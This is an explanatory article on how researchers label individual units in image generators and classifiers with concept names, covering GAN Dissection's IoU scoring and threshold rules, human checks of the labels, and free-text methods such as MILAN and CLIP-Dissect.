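# Using concept labels on individual units to compare what image generators represent

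## Generators, their units and why labels make them comparable

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers, sometimes together with a text prompt or the name of a class, into a picture. It contains thousands of internal units, each of which computes a small grid of values for every picture. Some of these units are active just where one kind of thing appears, such as trees or sofas, although nobody gave the network these concepts during training. Since 2018, researchers have labelled such units with names. They use the labels to compare what different generators represent, and to choose which units to switch on or off when editing a picture or tracing a fault.

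### From random numbers to a picture

The early experiments used generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which train two networks together. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to tell them apart from real photographs. The discriminator's errors and successes yield a gradient, a direction in which to adjust the generator's weights so that its next images will be harder to tell from photographs. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, describe the discriminator as an adaptive loss function that is discarded after training. Researchers then dissect the generator.

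Karras and colleagues introduced the Progressive GAN, which is named for the way it is trained. Training starts with 4×4-pixel images, then adds layers that repeatedly double the resolution, so the network learns the coarse structure of a scene before the fine detail. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) describes the version that most of the early work examined. This version takes a vector z of 512 random numbers, passes it through fifteen convolutional layers and outputs a 256×256-pixel image.

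A convolutional layer slides a set of small learned filters over the grids it receives, and each filter produces one output channel, called a unit. The channel's grid of values is the unit's activation map. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) uses "neuron" more loosely, to cover units and filters as well. Layer 4 of the Progressive GAN has 512 units with 8×8 maps, so each cell of a map corresponds to a block of 32×32 pixels in the finished picture. Layer 5 has 512 units at 16×16. Layer 14 has only 32 units, at the full 256×256, and the last layer combines these into red, green and blue.

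The training photographs came from the collection that Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) present in *LSUN*. They ran image searches for each category name combined with hundreds of adjectives, such as "messy" and "sunny". People then marked whether each image in a small sample belonged to the category, and a classifier used their answers to label the easy cases among the rest. They repeated this labeling in rounds. The result for scenes was about ten million photographs in ten categories, including 2.21 million kitchens and 1.26 million church exteriors. Each photograph is labeled only with its category, so the stoves in the kitchens and the trees beside the churches are unmarked. Karras and colleagues published results for all thirty LSUN categories, twenty of which are objects such as cars and dogs, using a separate generator for each. This gave later researchers a set of networks trained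 in the same way on different photographs.

Diffusion models, which have since taken over much of image generation, make pictures by removing noise in steps. In training, developers add known amounts of noise to photographs and the network learns to estimate that noise. Generating a new picture starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, a sampling rule removes part of that estimate, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the same network, often for some tens of rounds. Each round is called a denoising step, and the text prompt, if there is one, is a further input at every step. Diffusion models also have layers, units and activation maps. If the network is a transformer, a unit is one neuron of a feed-forward layer and its map covers patches of the image. The complication is that a diffusion unit has an activation map for every step, rather than one per picture as in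 a GAN.

### What a layer has to contain

Cut a GAN generator G at any layer. Call the part before the cut h, the part after it f, and the layer's activation maps, stacked together, r. Then

$$r = h(z), \qquad x = f(r) = f(h(z)) = G(z),$$

where x is the picture. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *GAN Dissection*, build their method on this split. At layer 4 of the Progressive GAN, r amounts to 512 × 8 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, and f has nothing else to work from.

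A segmentation model is a separate network that marks which pixels belong to which class of object. We write s_c(x) for the pixels it assigns to class c. Because x = f(r), we have s_c(x) = s_c(f(r)), which depends only on r. Anyone who has r can find out whether the picture will show a sofa, and where, by computing f(r). So r contains the information about every visible object.

This argument establishes little because it applies equally to every layer of the generator, the 512 random numbers at the start and the raw pixels at the end. It also applies to good and bad generators alike. Finding that some layer "contains information about sofas" would therefore not be a discovery. Layers and generators can differ, however, in how the information is arranged.

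Bau and colleagues make "arranged" precise by splitting r once more. Choose a set of units U and a set of positions P, and write

$$r = (r_{U,P},\; r_{\overline{U,P}}),$$

where the second part is everything outside the choice. The layer represents class c explicitly if the appearance of c at P depends mainly on the first part and hardly at all on the second. At one extreme the sofa is spread so thinly over all 512 units that only the rest of the network can decode it. At the other, a single unit carries it. The living-room generator that Bau and colleagues examined falls in between. Unit 37 of its layer 4 is active over sofas of many shapes and colours, by a measure of how far its active region overlaps with the sofa pixels, but 64 other units in the same layer match sofas too.

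The argument requires all the information to pass through the layer in question. In many diffusion networks it does not, because shortcut connections carry earlier maps around the middle layers and the partly denoised image itself carries over from one step to the next. A single layer at a single step may then hold only part of what ends up in the picture, so whether it represents a particular thing is an open question. The same question is open for classifiers, since a layer in a classifier can drop whatever does not help to tell the classes apart.

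### Why unit 37 has no namesake

Nothing about unit 37 of the living-room generator carries over to unit 37 of a kitchen generator, or even to unit 37 of a second living-room generator trained from a different random start. One reason is simple algebra. Let unit j have incoming weights $w_j$, a bias $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$, let σ be the nonlinear function that the layer applies, and let v be the layer's input. What a layer of N units passes on is a sum, and for any reordering π of the units

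$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} a_{\pi(j)}\,\sigma\!\left(w_{\pi(j)}^{\top} v + b_{\pi(j)}\right) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} a_j\,\sigma\!\left(w_j^{\top} v + b_j\right),$$

as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. The terms are the same and only their order has changed. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) notes that the channels of a convolutional network have the same freedom. A layer of 512 units thus has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with more than a thousand digits, and training settles on one of them by accident. The number 37 is an address, about as informative as a seat number.

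The size of an activation is also a poor basis for comparing generators. With the common ReLU nonlinearity, which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. The Progressive GAN normalises its activations across units at every position, which rules out this rescaling, but an activation of 8 in one generator still has no fixed relation to an activation of 8 in another.

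Units in different networks can differ in more than order and scale, so reordering and rescaling them is not enough to make them match. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers of identical design from different random starts, and all four reached similar accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. They ran the same photographs through the networks and paired each unit with the unit in another network whose activity correlated with it most strongly. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Many units had a close counterpart, but some had none. In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) compared groups of units by the spaces of activity they span, also in networks that differed only in their starting point, and found the layers less alike than people generally assumed.

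Li and colleagues could show the same photograph to two networks, but an ordinary GAN generator does not take photographs as input. A kitchen generator and a church generator can be given the same z, but the vector has no shared meaning across the two, and the resulting kitchen and church are unrelated. The generators therefore have no common stimulus on which to correlate their units.

Labels make units in different generators comparable by matching each unit to something outside both networks. Each generator produces its own pictures, one segmentation model marks the objects in all of them, and each unit gets the name of the concept that its activity matches best. Unit 37 in one generator and unit 412 in another may both get the label "sofa". Researchers can then compare how many units match sofas in each network, how many different concepts a layer covers, and at what depth a concept first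 appears, even if the networks have different numbers of layers and units. The project page for *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) lists units from layer 4 of a church generator: unit 365 draws trees, unit 43 domes, unit 14 grass, and unit 276 towers. Researchers can look for units that match these concepts in any other generator, even though the unit numbers apply only to this one.

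This correspondence is coarse. Two units labelled "sofa" may have different functions, and a unit that tracks something outside the vocabulary gets no label. There is some evidence, though, that the counts don't just reflect chance in one training run. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) retrained the classifier AlexNet from several random starts and found similar numbers of labelled units and distinct concepts each time. This result may not extend to GANs.

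### From units that respond to units that draw

*Network Dissection* introduced the automatic method. Earlier work, partly by the same people, had used human raters to show that single units in a scene classifier behave like object detectors. Bau and colleagues replaced the raters with a collection of photographs in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. They ran the photographs through a classifier, recorded every unit's activation map, and scored every unit against every concept. They also asked human judges to check the labels, using only units that people could interpret. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the judges accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of labels that people had written. In the first layer they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the collection included few concepts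 that describe what such early units detect.

In a classifier, objects in the input photograph cause units to respond. For example, Bau and colleagues (2020) studied a scene classifier whose training categories included "hangar" and "runway" but no aeroplane category. The activity of unit 150 alone was still enough to separate aeroplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy in photographs from a different dataset.

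In a generator the order is reversed, and units activate before the image exists. Unit 381 of the kitchen generator in the same paper is active where lampshades will appear, and is part of the computation that draws them. Researchers often still call generator units "detectors", which is misleading because there is not yet a picture in which to detect anything.

The unit may not cause the lampshade, even though it comes first. Something earlier in the network may drive both, or several units may produce the lampshade together. Unit 314 of the same generator tends to be active when the picture contains windows. A threshold on its peak activity predicts whether the picture will contain a large window with 78.2% accuracy, but the generator often draws large windows when the unit's activity is low, so other units can presumably produce them too. A label on a generator unit records a correlation,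 just as it does in a classifier. The advantage of a generator is that one can force the unit off and see whether the object disappears.

Researchers had tried switching off units to remove objects from generated images before automatic labels existed. In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) tried to remove the windows from generated bedrooms. They drew 52 boxes around windows by hand in 150 generated samples and fitted a simple statistical model to predict from a layer's activations whether a position lay inside a box. They then switched off all 200 units to which the model gave a positive weight. The windows mostly disappeared, and other objects took their place. The result was striking, but the experiment covered only one concept, relied on hand-drawn boxes, and did not label individual units.

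*GAN Dissection* joined the two lines of work in 2018. A generator produces images rather than taking them as input, so hand-marked photographs could not be used to label its units. Bau and colleagues instead had the generator produce images, used a segmentation model to mark them as people had marked the photographs for the classifier, and checked which units had been active in the marked regions. They applied this method to Progressive GANs trained on LSUN scenes. In 2020 they used the same segmentation model and thresholds to label the units of a scene classifier and a kitchen generator, so the labels for both networks came from the same list.

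## Labelling units by their overlap with segmented objects

*GAN Dissection* labels a unit based only on where in the picture it is active. It treats the unit's activation map as a rough outline and looks for the concept whose outline fits best, regardless of how the unit computes its values or what later layers do with them.

### From activation map to label

For a single unit, the procedure is:

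1. Draw a random vector z and generate a picture.
2. Record the unit's activation map as the generator runs.
3. Enlarge this grid, which has 8×8 values in layer 4, to the size of the picture. The values between grid points are weighted averages of their neighbours, so the enlarged map has smooth blobs rather than square blocks.
4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. These pixels form the unit's mask.
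5. Run the segmentation model on the picture, which gives one mask for each concept.
6. Repeat this over many pictures and compute, for every concept, how well its masks overlap with the unit's masks.
7. Keep the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds a cutoff.

The score in step 6 is intersection over union, or IoU. For unit u and concept c,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\left|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\,\right|}{\mathbb{E}_z\left|\,(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\,\right|}$$

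Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the enlarged activation map, $t_{u,c}$ is the threshold and $s_c(x)$ is the concept's mask. The unit's mask is the set of pixels where the map exceeds the threshold. The numerator is the number of pixels in both masks and the denominator is the number in at least one, each averaged over random inputs $z$. The score is 1 if the masks coincide in every image and 0 if they never overlap.

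Suppose that sofas cover 10% of all pixels, the unit's mask covers 8%, and the two overlap on 5%. Together they cover 10 + 8 − 5 = 13%, subtracting the overlap because it was counted twice. The IoU is 5/13, or 0.38. This is a fairly good match, although half of the sofa area lies outside the mask. IoU is a strict measure, since two masks of the same size score only one third when half of each lies inside the other.

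The averaging comes before the division, so pictures without sofas can also affect the score. For example, the figures above could come from two pictures. In the first, sofas cover 20%, the mask covers 14% and they overlap on 10%, which alone would give 10/24, or 0.42. The second has no sofa, but the unit is active on 2% of it. Pooling the two gives 10/26, the same 0.38 as before. Activity where there is no sofa lowers the unit's score, while a sofa-free picture in which the unit stays inactive leaves it unchanged.

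In their 2017 work on classifiers, Bau and colleagues had to restrict these sums to photographs with at least one annotated concept of the right category, because their dataset combined several sources and few photographs had every kind of annotation. A segmentation model makes this restriction unnecessary because it produces a full set of masks for every picture.

### Why the score counts two kinds of error

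IoU falls when a label is too broad or too narrow for the unit. A simpler score, the share of the unit's mask that falls on the concept, would not penalise broad labels. Every sofa pixel is also a furniture pixel, so "furniture" would score at least as well as "sofa" for every unit. The reverse score, the share of the concept that the mask covers, favours labels that are too narrow.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is active on the three pets. All three are animals, so by the first score "animal" is as good a label as "pet". Every dog and cat picture activates the unit, so by the second score "dog" and "cat" are also as good as "pet". The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog", 0.5 for "animal" and 0.33 for "cat".

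They turned the idea into two tests and applied them to 18 measures that researchers use, or could use, to judge labels. Both tests started from the correct concept for a unit. One deleted half of the concept's marks at random, and the other added random marks until there were twice as many. A usable measure should drop in both tests. Only five of the 18, including IoU, dropped for more than 90% of units in every version of the tests. On real units, IoU dropped for 93.6% after the deletions and 99.8% after the additions. Plain accuracy, the share of cases on which unit and concept agree, dropped for only 23.8% and 70.4%.

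The tests used units from image classifiers and language models, not image generators, but they concern how the score is calculated, which is the same for generators. Oikarinen and colleagues regard passing these tests as a minimum requirement. They also scored correct and incorrect labels for units whose function they knew in advance, such as the output units of a classifier. On a scale where 1 means that every correct label scores higher than every incorrect one, IoU reached 0.81, and the ordinary correlation between activations and concept reached 0.88. They suggest that IoU does worse because a mask records only whether an activation is above the threshold, and because no single threshold rule suits all units well.

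### Two rules for the threshold

The threshold sets the size of the mask, so the same unit can get quite different scores under different rules for choosing the threshold. Bau and colleagues changed their rule between 2018 and 2020.

The 2018 rule picks a separate threshold for every pair of unit and concept. Take a random pixel, and let M record whether it lies in the unit's mask and C whether it lies in the concept's mask. The entropy H of each is a measure of how uncertain its value is. The mutual information,

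$$I(M;C) = H(M) + H(C) - H(M,C),$$

is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. The joint entropy H(M,C) is the uncertainty about the pair. The rule chooses the threshold with the highest ratio of the two,

$$t_{u,c} = \arg\max_t \frac{I(M_t;\,C)}{H(M_t,\,C)},$$

which is 0 if mask and concept are unrelated and 1 if each fully determines the other. Bau and colleagues chose the thresholds on a separate set of pictures, so that they would not tune them on the pictures that supply the score.

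The table continues the sofa example. The middle row repeats the case above, and the other two rows show invented figures for a stricter and a looser threshold on the same unit. Sofas cover 10% of pixels in every row.

| Threshold | Mask | Overlap | IoU | Pixels on which the masks agree | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2% | 1.8% | 0.18 | 91.6% | 0.09 |
| Middle | 8% | 5% | 0.38 | 92.0% | 0.15 |
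| Low | 16% | 7% | 0.37 | 88.0% | 0.13 |

At the high threshold, almost the whole mask lies on sofas but most of the sofa area is missing. At the low one, the mask covers more sofa and also a good deal else. The rule picks the middle. (The ratio would also be high for a unit that is inactive exactly where the sofas are. Such a unit gets no sofa label, because its IoU is near 0.)

In 2018 a unit counted as matching a concept if its IoU exceeded 0.05 and its pixel accuracy exceeded 0.75. Pixel accuracy usually means the share of pixels on which the two masks agree, which is what the fifth column of the table shows. It barely changes there because most pixels lie outside both masks at every threshold. The accuracy condition matters more for large surfaces. If walls cover half of every picture and an unrelated mask covers a random half, they overlap on a quarter of the pixels and the IoU is 0.33,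 which passes the first condition. The accuracy is only 50%, so the second condition rejects the label.

The 2020 paper replaced this with a rule that does not depend on the concept. Bau and colleagues set each unit's threshold so that the unit exceeds it at 1% of positions across all pictures, and they dropped labels with an IoU below 4%. This is close to their 2017 rule for classifiers, which used the top 0.5% of activations and the same 4% cutoff. Their script *dissect_all.sh* sets the two 2020 values at the top and uses them for one network after another, including the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-152.

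Fixing the size of the mask limits the score. If the mask covers 1% of pixels and sofas cover 10%, the IoU can be at most 0.10, even if every pixel of the mask lies on a sofa. The unit in the table would fall from 0.38 to 0.10 or less without any change in the generator. For a concept that covers more than a quarter of all pixels, as walls might, the maximum is below 4%, so no unit can get the label. Low scores under this rule are therefore not as bad as they look. For example, unit 150 of the scene classifier is good at telling aeroplanes from other objects, but its IoU with aeroplane pixels is only 9.0%.

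The 2020 cutoff is lower than the 2018 one but further above what chance would produce. A mask that covers 1% of pixels and is unrelated to the concept has an expected IoU of at most 0.01, however large the concept is, so 4% is at least four times chance. Under the 2018 rule, masks can be of any size. An unrelated mask of 10% and a concept of 10% overlap on 1% of pixels by chance, which gives an IoU of 1/19, or 0.053, and an accuracy of 82%, just enough to pass both conditions. For concepts of that size, a label with an IoU of 0.06 is weak evidence and one with 0.3 is strong, but each adds one to the count of labelled units.

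*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) criticises the 4% cutoff of the classifier work as surprisingly low and unexplained, and adds that even the best example units reached an IoU of only 30%. The ceiling on IoU explains some of these low figures, since masks of 0.5% can reach an IoU of 30% only for concepts that cover less than about 1.7% of the pixels. The complaint about the missing explanation is fair, however, because nothing favours 4% over 3% or 6%. The best defence of the cutoff is a 2017 result from Bau and colleagues, who reported that other cutoffs changed the number of labelled units in each classifier but not the order of the classifiers. The two rules for generators produce such different scores that an IoU from the 2018 paper should not be compared with one from 2020.

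### The list of concepts

For the generators, the possible labels come from Unified Perceptual Parsing, a segmentation model that Xiao and colleagues published in 2018. They trained it on ADE20K, a collection of scene photographs in which people had outlined the objects. In *GAN Dissection*, this model supplies 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials.

Many units matched only part of an object, and there were only 29 part labels, so Bau and colleagues created more. For each connected patch of, say, chair pixels, they took the rectangle enclosing it and cut this in half, once horizontally and once vertically. The chair pixels in the top, bottom, left and right halves each became a separate concept. Doing this for 336 objects produced 1,344 artificial parts, more than three quarters of the 1,734 concepts on the list.

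Labels for the halves of objects help identify units that would otherwise get a poor score or a misleading name. A unit that is active on exactly the lower half of every chair, by area, has an IoU of 0.5 with "chair" and 1 with "bottom of chair". In the conference-room generator, separate units match the head and the body of a person, and in the kitchen generator, some units match the legs of tall stools.

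These parts are crude, though. The left half of a sofa is whichever half appears on the left of the picture, so it is a different end of the sofa when the camera moves to the other side. A unit that is active on whole sofas, but with its activation slightly off centre, could also be labelled as one half. In the hand-marked collection for classifiers, Bau and colleagues had instead merged labels that differed only in words such as "left" and "top".

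The 2020 list has 335 objects, 1,452 parts, 25 materials and 11 colours. (Bau and colleagues give the total as 1,825, but these figures add up to 1,823.) If every object again has four halves, 1,340 of the parts are artificial and 112 are ordinary. A fixed table assigns a colour name to each mixture of red, green and blue, so the colours need no segmentation model.

The segmentation model makes mistakes. Bau and colleagues report a mean IoU of 23.4% for objects, 28.8% for parts and 54.2% for materials. These are averages over all classes, and the model may well do better on common things such as sofas and tables. Still, a unit's score measures agreement with the model's outlines rather than a person's. The model's errors are worst on distorted pictures and can make two generators look more different than they are.

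One pixel can carry several labels at once. In the hand-marked collection, a black pixel on a cat's front leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". A unit may also exceed the cutoff for more than one concept, in which case the procedure keeps only the concept with the highest score. A unit that is active on both sofas and beds is therefore labelled as a sofa unit or a bed unit, with a low score because half of its activity falls outside the label. Later work allows labels that combine concepts. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) joins single concepts with logical operators, merges their masks pixel by pixel accordingly, and scores the result with the same IoU. Such a label could be "sofa OR bed", or "sofa AND NOT" some other concept.

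### A table unit and a sofa unit

*GAN Dissection* illustrates the method with two high-scoring units. Unit 65 in layer 3 of a dining-room generator matches tables with an IoU of 0.34, measured over 1,000 generated pictures. The pictures that activate it most show tables of different colours, materials and shapes, from different angles, some bare and some cluttered. Bau and colleagues could find nothing that the highlighted regions had in common except that they were tables. This variety is better evidence than the IoU alone, because it makes the unit unlikely to be following a colour or texture that tables happen to share.

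Unit 37 in layer 4 of the living-room generator matches sofas with an IoU of 0.29. If a unit's mask and its matched objects cover equal areas, about 45% of each lies inside the other for this unit, and 51% for the table unit. Some of the mismatch is unavoidable, because layer 4's cells are too coarse to trace an armrest, even for a unit that responds only to sofas.

Like the sofa unit, the table unit (unit 65) has others like it. Of the 512 units in its layer, 30 others match tables or parts of tables, so switching off unit 65 alone may not remove the tables.

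A good score also does not prove that a unit's activity follows an object's position in the picture. In photographs of living rooms, the ceiling is nearly always at the top, so a unit that was active along the top edge of every picture would overlap with ceilings even if it had nothing to do with them. The first layer of the living-room generator has almost no units that match objects, and the two exceptions tend to match the ceiling. Tables and sofas vary more in position, so it is less plausible that units 65 and 37 score well just by being active in a fixed part of the picture.

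### Checking the labels against people

Bau and colleagues compared their automatic labels with human ones for a single layer, layer 4 of a living-room generator. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at the pictures that most strongly activated each of the layer's 512 units, with the active patches highlighted, and described the patches in one or two words. Five to nine workers described each unit, producing 3,728 descriptions in all.

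Bau and colleagues counted 201 units as interpretable to people because at least half of the descriptions of each unit used the same word, such as "sofa", "fireplace" or "wicker". The automatic method gave 154 of these units a confident label (one with an IoU above 0.05). For 104 of the 154, the label matched the word people had chosen. Most of the other 50 labels differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" instead of "sofa", "curtain" instead of "window" and "painting" instead of "picture".

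In a second round, workers rated the labels instead of writing them. Most raters accepted the human label for each of the 201 units and the automatic label for 149 of the 154 (97%).

The five failures arose because the workers and the algorithm had looked at different evidence. The workers saw only the 20 pictures with the highest activations, whereas the algorithm used 1,000. Workers labelled one unit "sofa" because the highlighted regions in its top 20 pictures were mostly sofas and rarely ceilings. The algorithm labelled it "ceiling" because the unit was active mostly on ceilings across the 1,000 pictures. Neither label is clearly wrong, since the unit's highest activations seem to be on sofas and its more ordinary ones on ceilings, and a single word cannot express both.

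The remaining 47 units had a clear meaning to people but no confident automatic label. Some matched things missing from the list. Unit 11, for instance, is consistently active on white letterbox bars, the stripes along the top and bottom of some pictures. The segmentation model has no class for such abstract shapes, so no concept could score well. Bau and colleagues expected segmentation models with more concepts to label more of these units.

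The 97% covers only the units that the method labelled. If the 47 units without a label count as misses, the method found an acceptable label for 149 of the 201 units that people could interpret, or 74%. This is close to the 71% that judges had accepted for the last convolutional layer of the classifier AlexNet.

The ratings are also a lenient test, because raters who look only at a unit's most active patches can judge whether the label fits those patches but do not see the sofas on which the unit was inactive. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this kind of check amounts to the first of the simple scores above, the share of active places that contain the concept. In their test with added marks, that score did not drop for any unit. Raters would presumably have accepted "furniture" for many of the sofa units too. The 104 exact matches are stronger evidence for the labels, because the workers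 chose those words without seeing the algorithm's labels.

The workers did not agree on the meaning of the other 311 units, and the comparison excluded these units. Some of them may have automatic labels with an IoU just above 0.05, and the check does not show how many of those labels a person would accept.

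## Labelling units with free-text descriptions

The letterbox-bar unit of the living-room generator went unlabelled because the segmentation model had no class for letterbox bars. To add one, someone would have to notice that it was missing, outline the bars in many pictures, and retrain the segmentation model.

A longer list of concepts would not help with some units. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, describe a unit in a scene classifier that is active on grass near animals but not on other grass. The label "grass" is too broad for this unit, and joining concepts with AND, OR and NOT doesn't help because these operators cannot express "near". Other units in their collection match "splashes of water", "long, thin objects" or "the top boundaries of horizontal objects". Their method, MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic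 annotation of neurons), generates a phrase for each unit instead of choosing one from a list.

### How MILAN writes a description

MILAN starts with the 15 images that activate a unit most. For a generator, these are images it produced. MILAN then marks the region of each image where the activation exceeds the unit's 99th percentile, much like the 1% rule that Bau and colleagues used in 2020. The images and their marked regions form the unit's exemplar set, E.

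A captioning model then estimates p(d|E), the probability that a person looking at E would write the description d. Hernandez and colleagues adapted a captioner for single images to describe what a set of regions has in common. An image classifier converts each picture into numbers at five depths, covering both fine texture and whole objects. MILAN adds up these numbers over the marked region, and a decoder turns the results from the 15 pictures into a phrase, one word at a time.

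The captioner alone would often choose a vague phrase, because vague phrases fit many sets of images. A second model, trained only on the text of human descriptions, therefore estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN picks the description

$$d^{*} = \arg\max_d \left[\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)\right].$$

When λ = 1, the expression in brackets is the pointwise mutual information between the description d and the images E, which is the logarithm of the factor by which knowing E multiplies the probability of d. The table uses natural logarithms and invented probabilities for a unit that is active on splashes of water.

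| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 0.08 | 0.02 | −2.53 | −1.74 | 1.39 |
| splashes of water | 0.04 | 0.00002 | −3.22 | −1.05 | 7.60 |
| splash foam water spray | 0.00001 | 0.000000001 | −11.51 | −7.37 | 9.21 |

Without the second term, "water" scores highest because people would write it twice as often for these images. But they would also write it for many other units. "Splashes of water" is a thousand times rarer overall, and at λ = 0.2 this outweighs its lower probability for these images. At λ = 1 the garbled phrase scores highest because nobody writes such things. Hernandez and colleagues found that full weight on the second term produced disfluent text, so they set λ to 0.2. At that setting, a description half as probable as another given the images scores higher if it is more than 32 times rarer overall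 (2 to the power 1/0.2). They also considered only 50 candidates, all of which had a high probability under the captioner.

### The human descriptions behind MILAN

Both models learn from descriptions that Hernandez and colleagues collected on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Workers saw a unit's 15 images with the active regions highlighted and summarised in one sentence what the regions showed. Three workers described each unit, each taking about 30 seconds. The collection covers about 20,000 units in seven models: two AlexNet and two ResNet-152 classifiers, a vision transformer called DINO, and two BigGANs, which are GANs that take the class to draw as part of their input. One BigGAN was trained on the object photographs of ImageNet and the other on the scene photographs of Places365. They contribute 3,744 and 4,992 units respectively, together more than two fifths of the total.

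The descriptions cover much more than object names. For one classifier unit, the three workers wrote "objects that are in pairs", "two of the same object next to each other" and "the edge of two round things next to each other". In the ImageNet BigGAN, adjectives make up 7.8% of the words describing units in the first annotated layer and 22.8% in the last, where units are closer to the output image.

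People also use different words for the same thing, as with the three phrases for paired objects, so a check that counted only identical words would reject many good descriptions.

### What the transfer scores mean

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by training it on some units and comparing its descriptions of other units with the human ones. Their measure was BERTScore, which relies on the language model BERT to turn each word into a vector that depends on its context. Let $x_1, \dots, x_m$ be the vectors for the generated description and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ those for the human one, all scaled to length 1. Then

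$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i}\max_j x_i^{\top} y_j, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j}\max_i x_i^{\top} y_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

P is high if every generated word has a close counterpart in the human description, and R is high if every word in the human description has a close counterpart in the generated one. "Antique cars" thus gets credit for matching "old automobiles". F combines P and R and is the reported score. Raw scores tend to be high even for unrelated English sentences, so researchers often rescale them to put unrelated pairs near 0. Hernandez and colleagues probably did this, since some of their scores are as low as 0.01.

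| Training units | Test units | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of each network | Rest of the ImageNet BigGAN | 0.49 |
| 90% of each network | Rest of the Places365 BigGAN | 0.52 |
| 90% of each network | Rest of the four classifiers | 0.28 to 0.47 |
| Classifiers | Both BigGANs | 0.34 |
| Both BigGANs | Classifiers | 0.27 |

A score of 0.34 is an average similarity of wording, not the share of descriptions that are right. "Left edge of a car" would score well against "right edge of a car". The scores are most useful for comparing methods on the same units. Hernandez and colleagues held out each classifier in turn and trained MILAN on the other networks. MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38, against 0.21 to 0.25 for Network Dissection. Part of this gap comes from the format, because a one-word label can't match all the words of a sentence. Leaving out the second term of MILAN's formula lowered its scores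 by only 0.01 to 0.08, so most of its performance comes from the captioner.

The scores of 0.34 for transfer from classifiers to generators and 0.27 for the reverse aren't directly comparable, because they come from different test units and BigGAN units are easier to describe. When MILAN has been trained on other units of the same network, it scores about 0.51 on BigGANs and 0.34 on classifiers, weighting each network by its number of test units. Training only on classifiers lowers the BigGAN score by 0.17, while training only on generators lowers the classifier score by 0.07. A captioner trained only on classifiers therefore describes generator units considerably worse than one trained on units of the same generator. Hernandez and colleagues had only one generator architecture, so their scores don't show how well MILAN would describe units in other kinds of generators.

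Different people's descriptions of the same unit score only 0.26 against each other for the ImageNet BigGAN and 0.24 for the Places365 one. These scores may not be comparable with MILAN's, because it is easier for a description to score well when it can match any of three human descriptions than when it is compared with only one. A model that always writes short, typical phrases may also match everyone's descriptions a little. The scores therefore don't show that MILAN describes units better than people do.

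MILAN's phrases are short and repetitive. Across all the transfer tests, they average 2.7 words and use about 1,000 different words, while people's descriptions average 4.5 words and use 4,600 different words. After training only on classifiers, MILAN described all 8,736 BigGAN units with 202 different words. People used 1,147 for the first annotated layer of the ImageNet BigGAN alone. MILAN can combine its words and can in principle write any phrase, but its vocabulary in this test was much smaller than the list of more than 1,700 concepts in *GAN Dissection*.

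MILAN's descriptions can be vaguer than human ones. People described one unit of the ImageNet BigGAN as "sea life", while MILAN described it as "similar color patterns". Hernandez and colleagues attribute such vagueness to concepts missing from the training descriptions. For another unit of the same generator, MILAN's description, "dog noses", was more specific than the human one, "noses". Imperfect descriptions can still be searched by keyword, and Hernandez and colleagues used them to find classifier units that respond to faces or written text.

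### Matching units to words with CLIP

MILAN needs tens of thousands of human descriptions, though no outlines of objects. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs neither. It uses CLIP, a pair of networks trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a vector, the other does the same for text, and training brings the vectors of matching pairs close together. CLIP can therefore estimate how well any word fits any image.

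CLIP-Dissect takes a network, a set of unlabelled probe images and a list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. It first computes the match between every image and every word. It then runs the images through the network and records each unit's activation, averaged over the whole activation map, so that each image yields one number per unit. Finally, it gives the unit the word that best fits the images that activate it most. In its simpler form, the score of a word t is

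$$\mathrm{score}(t) = \sum_{x \in B} \log p(t \mid x) - \lambda \log p(t),$$

where B is the set of most activating images, p(t|x) is CLIP's probability for the word given image x, and p(t) is the average probability of the word over the image sets of all units in the layer. This has the same form as MILAN's criterion, but CLIP supplies the probabilities without further training. The version that worked best uses 100 images and gives the lower-ranked ones slightly less weight.

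With this method, Oikarinen and Weng labelled five layers of the classifier ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection. They judged the labels a good match for 65.5% of 500 randomly chosen units. Adding a concept requires only adding a word to the list. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) applies the method across the layers of several vision transformers. The trade-off for this speed is that averaging the activation map discards where in the image the unit responds, and a single word cannot express "grass near animals".

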